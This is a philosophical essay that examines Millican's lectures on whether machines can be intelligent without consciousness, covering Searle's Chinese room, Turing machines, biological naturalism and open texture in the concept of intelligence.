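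He also objects that the Chinese room is wildly implausible, since nobody could keep up a conversation by consulting books by hand. This doesn't damage Searle's cautious claim, because if following a program were enough for understanding, it would be enough at any speed. Such a rule book has become available since 2018 in the form of the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download. Each word or part of a word in its replies takes roughly two arithmetical operations for each of its 405 billion parameters. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 26,000 years to produce one. Searle can fairly say that his room is possible in principle, but few people have reliable intuitions about what a process on that scale could or couldn't understand.

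### Noughts and crosses, and a lumberjack

In the eighth University of Oxford lecture, Millican concedes to Searle that a computer tutor in chemistry might have no idea that its symbols had anything to do with chemicals. He suggests that its processing could still be intelligent, because it would resemble a human expert's reasoning in the relevant ways. Millican sees no need to accept Searle's assumption that an intelligent system must understand what its own symbols mean.

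Millican then looks for computers with a better claim to meaning than the tutor has. One example is a short program that plays noughts and crosses. If you open in a corner, it replies in the centre, the only move that doesn't lose. It finds this move by following every possible line of play to its end, rather than by looking it up in a table. The two players could fill the remaining eight squares in 40,320 different orders, though many games end sooner. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best move for itself on its turns and that you will choose the worst move for it on yours.

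The program isn't aware of anything, but its steps follow the real relations between positions in the game. Searle's objection seems weaker here than it does for trees, because a position is not a physical object and may consist entirely of its relations to other positions.

A critic could reply that the processing isn't really about noughts and crosses. In another game, two players take turns to claim numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to fifteen wins. This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to fifteen. The program could play either game without changing its reasoning. That matters for what its symbols mean, but much less for whether its reasoning is intelligent. The example's use of exhaustive search is a bigger weakness, because Millican's response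 to Blockhead relied on clever processing, and exhaustive search isn't very clever.

Millican puts the example aside anyway, because thought about abstract objects is a difficult subject and Searle cares mainly about thoughts of physical things. Millican's example for physical things is a robotic lumberjack, a crane with sensors and saws. It works out which trees to fell and which to leave, taking account of conservation, and deals with whatever it finds. If a storm blows some trees down overnight, it detects them in the morning, cuts them up and clears the way. Real trees activate its internal symbol for a tree, which leads to real cutting. Searle could sit in the cabin and process the crane's messages in Chinese without knowing that he was felling anything, but his ignorance wouldn't show that the crane's symbols had no connection with trees.

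If the crane saws down a telegraph pole, though, it may have mistaken the pole for a tree, or its symbol may stand for anything tall and upright. Its sensors and saws don't determine which. The natural way to decide is to ask what the designers intended, but then the symbol seems to get its meaning from them after all. Searle calls this derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A French phrase for being thirsty, for example, has intentionality only because French speakers use it to express real thirst. Millican doesn't insist on the word "semantic" for the crane, and calls its links to the world quasi-semantic. That is probably wise, and his argument about intelligence doesn't require a stronger claim.

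Millican thinks Searle's terms cover two different ideas. A symbol has objective significance when it is connected to things in the world without anyone having to interpret it. It has subjective significance when it means something to the creature that has it, which requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it. Searle holds that even an unconscious thought must be able to become conscious. If he builds this requirement into the meaning of intentionality, and then makes intentionality necessary for intelligence, it follows without the Chinese room argument that only conscious beings are intelligent.

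Millican therefore sorts information processing by whether it is conscious and whether it is embodied. It is both in people and the higher animals, embodied but not conscious in the robotic lumberjack, and neither in the chemistry tutor program, whose output is about chemistry only because people interpret it that way. Searle would reserve the word "intelligent" for people and animals. But one robotic lumberjack might hack down everything in its path while another chose carefully what to cut, and Millican asks what reason, apart from prejudice, we have for refusing to call the careful one more intelligent.

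Philosophers still disagree about whether language models belong with the tutor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings only if the right sort of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that Searle may have been right about the programs of 1980, but that language models do have a way of connecting words to meanings. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how words bear on one another, from referential semantics, which concerns what they stand for. A model could have plenty of inferential semantics while its links to actual trees still depended on the people who wrote its training text.

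William Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, thinks that relations among symbols may be enough for understanding. He defends his claim that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, was once in a sort of Chinese room, because the words spelled into her hand meant nothing to her. On his account, she came to understand them by linking her internal representations of the words to her internal representations of things. Both sets were in her brain, so the links were between symbols. This is a good reply to Searle, because human brains also contain representations of things, not the things themselves. But it requires a system to represent things as well as words, and in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) Rapaport doubts that language models have, or at least use, a proper model of the world.

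Rapaport lists many other things that he thinks intelligence requires and language models lack, including curiosity, goals of their own and concern for the truth, though he warns that parts of the list may already be out of date. He deliberately leaves out experience in the sense of what it is like to see red or feel pain. Someone can therefore be as sceptical as Rapaport about current models and still agree with Millican that feeling is not the test of intelligence.

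### Whether computers are conscious

Millican's argument so far would still hold if computers turned out to be conscious, but he also thinks there is no reason to believe that they are. He begins by observing that what feels good is usually good for us and what feels bad usually isn't. For example, honey tastes delicious, and calories were scarce where humans evolved, while injuries hurt. He argues that this match is too close to be a coincidence and that natural selection could have produced it only if feelings affected what animals did. If feelings had no effect, an animal that enjoyed its injuries would have survived as well as one that hated them.

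William James made much the same argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If feelings had no effects, he asked, why shouldn't burning be delightful and breathing be agony? He admitted exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal.

Millican takes this as overwhelming evidence that consciousness does something, even if nobody can say how. He uses it against the philosophers' idea of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. He trusts evolutionary theory more than such speculation, which makes consciousness look useless because a zombie would apparently function just as well as we do.

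He then applies the argument to Turing's polite convention. Other people and I are products of the same evolution and work in broadly the same way. I know that my conscious purposes affect my actions, so I have good reason to think that theirs do too. None of this applies to a computer. Millican has written game-playing programs and knows roughly why a chess program moves its knight. He may say that it wanted to avoid mate, but he doesn't think that a conscious desire helped to cause the move. He can therefore deny that computers are conscious without becoming a solipsist, and he has clearly found the flaw in Turing's reply.

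It is harder to conclude from this that consciousness is something over and above information processing. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. On this view, pain, for example, is the state that registers damage and makes an animal avoid it. It has effects because the processing does, and natural selection would match it to injury just as Millican describes. He says consciousness is causally active and so can't be a mere abstraction from patterns of processing, but a running program is causally active too. When a chess program calculates that a move loses its queen, the result of that calculation stops it making the move.

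His point about knowing how the program works also proves less than it seems to. A complete account of the neurons that make someone pull their hand out of a fire wouldn't show that the fire didn't hurt. Explaining the mechanism leaves the question open unless Millican already knows that pain isn't part of what the neurons are doing, or that it couldn't be part of what a program does. At one point in the lecture he fully accepts that computers are not conscious, and at another he says only that there is no reason to suppose they are. His argument supports the second conclusion. He expects understanding consciousness to take at least one more conceptual revolution, perhaps in biochemistry or physics, and until that happens it seems too early to rule out conscious computers.

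To rule them out, he would need a positive reason to think that consciousness depends on biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to provide one in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He questions whether computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to Seth's view, gives the example that neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but considers it more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

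Functionalists answer the point about simulation by saying that some simulations do what the original does. A simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but as a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* observes, a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, which is what the two sides disagree about.

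Even sympathetic readers of Seth have trouble saying which feature of life matters. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to rely so much on the theory that the brain works by prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, similarly complains that biological naturalists in general don't always make clear what animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, goes further and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness. Seth's view is a serious possibility and would give Millican the reason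 he needs, but it is currently no better established than functionalism.

A machine's statements about itself are unlikely to settle whether it is conscious. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that millions of people will credit chatbots with humanlike consciousness because the chatbots mimic human talk and play human roles. A model that has learned from what people write about grief can write well about grief whether or not it feels any, so its descriptions are much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person. That supports Jefferson's suspicion of artificial signals, although chatbots are not the easy contrivance he had in mind. Birch also thinks that AI could have a form of consciousness very unlike ours, and that current theories are too immature to detect it. If so, a machine's failure to report feelings would also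 be weak evidence that it has none.

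## Why Millican rests the case on the Turing machine

If a machine could be intelligent without feeling anything, its intelligence would have to consist in something else. Millican's answer is information processing, an idea he takes from Turing (1936), *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. In that paper, Turing tackled the decision problem, which was to find a mechanical method for deciding whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. He proved that there is no such method, but first he had to define exactly what a mechanical method is.

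### Four rules and a tape

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing imagined one working on squared paper. This clerk uses a limited number of symbols and can see only a few squares at a time. He also has a limited number of states of mind, since if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. His next step depends only on his state of mind and the symbols in front of him. Turing concluded that a machine could do the same work, with a tape instead of paper and numbered states instead of states of mind.

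A Turing machine has a tape of no fixed length, divided into squares. A head sits over one square at a time. It can read the symbol there, erase it or print another, and then move one square left or right. A table of rules gives the machine's next action for each combination of state and symbol. In the third University of Oxford lecture, Millican demonstrates Turing's first example, which has four rules and starts in state 1 on a blank tape.

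| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

In state 1 the machine finds a blank square, prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2. It leaves the next square blank, moves right and goes into state 3, where it prints 1 and moves right again. In state 4 it skips another square and returns to state 1. The tape now holds a 0, a gap, a 1 and another gap, and the machine repeats these steps forever. Turing left the gaps because his more complicated machines need those squares for rough work.

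With a binary point in front, the digits 010101... stand for a quarter plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth and so on, which adds up to one third. So the machine computes one third, although its table contains no fractions. Millican also ran a machine from Charles Petzold's annotated edition of the paper. That machine computes the square root of two by the same sort of steps, and it took two million steps to produce about 34 binary digits.

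Turing then showed how to write any such table as a line of text. Each rule lists the present state, the symbol read, the symbol printed, the move and the next state. State 1 becomes DA and state 2 becomes DAA, while a blank is D, a 0 is DC and a 1 is DCC. The first rule above becomes DADDCRDAA, where R means "move right". Semicolons separate the rules, so the whole machine becomes a string of symbols that can be written on another machine's tape.

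The universal machine starts with such a string at the left end of its tape. Further right, it keeps a record of the described machine's tape, position and state. In the fourth University of Oxford lecture, Millican compares this record to what you would need to write down to stop in the middle of a calculation and resume it later. The universal machine reads the state and symbol from the latest record, moves left to find the rule that begins with them, and returns to write the next record with the change the rule requires. With the four rules above on its tape, it computes the same digits as the machine they describe, and with Petzold's rules it computes the square root of two. Its own table stays the same whichever rules are on the tape, much as one laptop can run both a chess program and a chemistry tutor.

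According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by a step-by-step method, without insight or luck. The American logician Alonzo Church had defined calculability differently and reached a similar conclusion about the decision problem. Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Their equivalence is good evidence for the thesis, but nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea. Millican calls Turing's argument from the clerk plausible, but not a proof.

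It is unclear how far Turing based the machine on the clerk. He compares it to "a man in the process of computing a real number" near the start of the paper, but leaves the full argument until section 9. Millican treats that argument as a justification of the model, and his chapter for Muggleton and Chater follows the same order, with the section called "Justifying the Turing Machine" coming after those that introduce the machines and their fundamental ideas. His own case doesn't depend on whether Turing thought of the clerk or the machine first, because once the table is complete, the "state of mind" is only a label for some of its rows, and anything that can follow the rows can carry out the computation.

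### Darwin and the missing mind

Millican concludes from this that a machine can process information without understanding it, and that we can describe the processing without mentioning a mind. In the last University of Oxford lecture, he compares this to earlier changes in how scientists explain things.

Before Galileo, scholars explained nearly everything by purpose. They said a stone fell because it was made mostly of earth and was striving to reach its natural place at the centre of the universe. Galileo's telescope helped show that the Earth wasn't at the centre, so this couldn't be why stones fell. The new physics began from inertia, the principle that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Descartes tried to explain forces by bodies bumping into one another. Newton instead gave a mathematical law for gravity that required no contact, and Einstein later replaced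 Newton's force with the curvature of spacetime. Each of them changed what could count as an explanation, and people found each new kind strange.

Darwin is the closest comparison. People had taken how well animals fit their surroundings as proof of an intelligent designer, but Darwin showed that inherited variation and natural selection could produce that fit without anyone intending it. Millican argues that, similarly, people had met sophisticated information processing only in conscious creatures with purposes, and Turing showed that it needs neither consciousness nor purposes.

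The idea that a device could calculate without understanding is older than Turing. Pascal built adding machines in the seventeenth century, and Lovelace saw that Babbage's engine might work on music. Turing added an exact account of how much such a device could do, which turned out to be everything that anyone could do by following rules.

The comparison with Darwin has a weakness, because somebody has to write a Turing machine's table. A critic can say that the machine still depends on the programmer's mind, whereas natural selection doesn't need a programmer. Millican can answer that his claim is about what happens while the machine is running, when the programmer need not be involved. Language models also weaken the criticism, because developers choose the training text and procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which a model answers a particular question.

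Luciano Floridi, another philosopher of computing, also thinks Turing began a revolution, but he describes it as a change in humanity's picture of itself. In his account, Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin put us among the animals, and Freud showed that we don't fully know our own minds. After Turing, we are coming to see ourselves as informational organisms among many other agents. Millican would give Galileo some of Copernicus's credit and Hume most of Freud's. He agrees that these discoveries changed how we see our place in the world, but he cares more about the new methods of explanation. That emphasis suits his argument better, because people could come to think of themselves as informational organisms for bad reasons, and it wouldn't follow that any machine was intelligent.

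### Tortoises and mooring rights

Millican thinks most discussions of machine intelligence go wrong by trying to fit computers into concepts we already have. He says in the lecture that his 2013 essay develops this point. He relies on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture. Most of our concepts have open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to every possible case.

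In an 1869 *Punch* cartoon, a woman wants to take a collection of animals on a train. The porter has a fare for dogs but lets insects travel free. He decides that cats, rabbits and parrots are dogs, but that the tortoise is an insect.

Courts face the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a law defines marriage as between a man and a woman, and people then begin to change sex. Or suppose only children raised by their own parents have ever inherited, and a plague makes adoption common. A judge can't settle these cases from the old wording alone, so someone has to decide how the law should apply. Millican also uses the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces every plank over the years while the shipwright keeps the old ones and builds a second ship from them. If Theseus's ship has permanent mooring rights, a court may have to decide which ship holds them.

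Millican concludes that we should revise the concept of intelligence now that machines do things only conscious beings used to do. He thinks the revised concept needn't withstand every future discovery, let alone every logical possibility. He says we have "every right to ignore crazy thought experiments", though he admits that this claim is controversial.

Millican is right that a useful concept doesn't have to cope with Block's impossible machine. But he himself used our reaction to that machine to show what we expect of intelligence. Imaginary cases can separate features that always go together in practice, which helps us see which of them we care about. The ship of Theseus is useful for the same reason, even though a real dispute over such a ship is unlikely.

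### Speaking of machines thinking

In 1950, Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he expected that by the end of the century people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Millican thinks this hints at a better reply to Jefferson than Turing's argument about solipsism. If the concept of thinking is changing, Turing needn't accept that it includes consciousness.

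Millican thinks this forecast has proved quite accurate. In the seventh University of Oxford lecture, he imagines playing chess against a computer that displays its analysis. When someone asks why it is taking so long, he replies that it is thinking hard, because it has realised that defending its king with a knight will cost it a pawn. The display puts the computer only a tenth of a pawn behind overall, so he adds that it must be expecting its pieces to become more active. Hardly anyone would object that the computer isn't literally thinking or expecting anything.

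Sandis and Harper (2021), in *The AI of the Beholder*, stress that Turing was predicting how we would talk, not that computers would think. By the time people spoke of machines thinking, they would also mean something different by "thinking", so the forecast is poor evidence for machine intelligence. Tortoises would still have four legs if the porter persuaded every passenger to call them insects, because changing how people use a word doesn't change the thing they apply it to.

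People also say that a lawn is thirsty when it needs water. Searle calls this "as if" intentionality, because the lawn doesn't really want anything. Millican's description of the chess computer is better justified, because the computer has compared the lines of play he mentions and the description helps to predict its next move. But the computer's analysis justifies the description, and would do so even if everyone were too pedantic to use the word "thinking".

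The forecast has also come true more clearly for chess computers than for chatbots. Anyone who says that a language model understands a question can still expect to be contradicted, and some of the philosophers discussed above deny that the model's words mean anything.

### Dogs, drivers and catching a ball

Millican's better evidence is how we judge intelligence in each other and in animals. We treat it as a matter of degree and relative to a subject, since someone can be clever at chemistry and hopeless at chess. We judge it mainly by performance, especially by how quickly and flexibly someone copes with something new. He argues that none of this has much to do with phenomenology, or what an experience is like from the inside.

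A dog may want you to throw its ball as strongly as a person wants anything, but we don't think this makes it any cleverer. Expert drivers can arrive at work with almost no memory of the journey, though they stopped at the lights and avoided pedestrians, while learners are aware of everything they do. Similarly, a strong chess player asked to explain a move may say only that it was the right move in that kind of position, whereas a beginner can list all the reasons.

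These examples show that more feeling doesn't make something more intelligent. Searle could accept that and still hold that intelligence requires some consciousness, just as a car needs some fuel even though a fuller tank doesn't make it faster. Millican says that you wouldn't call the expert driver unconscious, and the driver presumably paid close attention when learning. So the examples don't refute Searle, but they mean he needs some other reason to make consciousness a requirement.

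Millican's last example compares arithmetic with catching a ball. Most people find arithmetic hard and catching easy, but arithmetic takes very little processing. To catch a ball, you have to run, keep your balance, predict where the ball will be and get your hand there in time. Millican concludes that our intuitions about processing are unreliable and that dogs are very intelligent in this respect.

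This is in tension with his main claim. If people think that long division takes more intelligence than making a good catch, their judgements of intelligence don't follow the sophistication of the processing. Millican could reply that they are trying to judge the processing and getting it wrong. That reply is plausible, but it makes the example a reason to improve the ordinary concept of intelligence rather than evidence of what the concept already is.

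He also needs a way to say which processing is sophisticated, and the theory of 1936 doesn't provide one. The four-rule machine and a program that plays grandmaster chess are both Turing machines, and Block's machine would be one too, with an absurdly long table. The Church–Turing thesis ignores time and memory, but on Millican's account it is the limits on these that separate clever processing from brute lookup. The thesis also doesn't imply that there is a step-by-step method for conversation or for teaching chemistry. People had to find that out by building programs and seeing how well they did. Turing's 1936 paper therefore removes the objection that only a mind could do the processing, but showing that a particular machine is intelligent takes some test of performance.

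### Changing the subject

A critic could still object that Millican has changed the question. Turing asked whether machines can think, and Millican answers that they can if we adjust the concept of intelligence to include them.

Astronomers could have faced the same complaint when they began to call the Earth a planet. The word had meant a star that wanders across the sky, which the Earth doesn't do. But the change was justified because the new classification grouped bodies that move in the same way for the same reasons. Millican's revision would be justified if the same sort of processing explained why people and machines succeed at hard tasks. He claims this of his imagined chemistry tutor, but somebody would still have to show it for any actual machine.

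Whether to revise the word "intelligent" also depends on what we use it for, just as a judge who lets adopted children inherit considers the purpose of inheritance. If we call people intelligent to decide who should handle a difficult problem, their processing matters, and Millican's revision makes sense. If we want to know whether something can suffer, its feelings matter, but his revision leaves that question open because he treats consciousness separately. His case is weaker for the word "thinking", which many people use for something they experience. Turing used "thinking" and "intelligence" interchangeably, and Millican speaks of "inanimate thought", but nearly all his evidence is about intelligence.

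On one reading of the 1950 paper, Turing was already revising the concept deliberately. He refused to let a survey of ordinary usage decide the question, replaced it with a new one, and hoped that thinking would eventually be explained in mechanical terms. This reading fits Gonçalves's comparison with the word "universe", and it would make Millican's proposal a continuation of Turing's. Turing's forecast about usage supports it less than it seems to, because he says that usage will change, not that it should. Millican is more cautious and presents the revision as what Turing ought to have said to Jefferson.

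Diane Proudfoot's reading is further from Millican's. It starts from the 1948 report, where Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" because whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Once someone has worked out the rules behind a machine's behaviour, they may no longer be tempted to call it intelligent. Proudfoot takes Turing to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as many philosophers think colour is. On such a view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. Michael Wheeler also puts the phrase "emotional concept" at the centre of his account of Turing, but he criticises Proudfoot's treatment of it.

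If Proudfoot is right, the interrogator's verdict in the imitation game is part of what makes a machine intelligent, not just evidence about its processing. People's reactions would then matter much more than Millican allows, though only their reactions in the game, not everything they say about a chess computer. But it is hard to decide whose reactions count. ELIZA impressed some of its users, but not those who had read its script. If knowing the rules disqualifies an observer, then Millican, who has written game-playing programs and knows in outline how a chess program works, is a bad judge of chess computers. If it doesn't, a machine could stop being intelligent when somebody publishes its code.

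Millican avoids this problem by making intelligence a feature of the processing, independent of any observer. He could still give people's reactions a smaller role. People identified gold by its colour and weight before chemists knew what it was, and chemists later found that some of what had been collected was pyrite. Similarly, we could use our reactions to pick out the first examples of intelligence, then correct some of those judgements after studying how the examples work.
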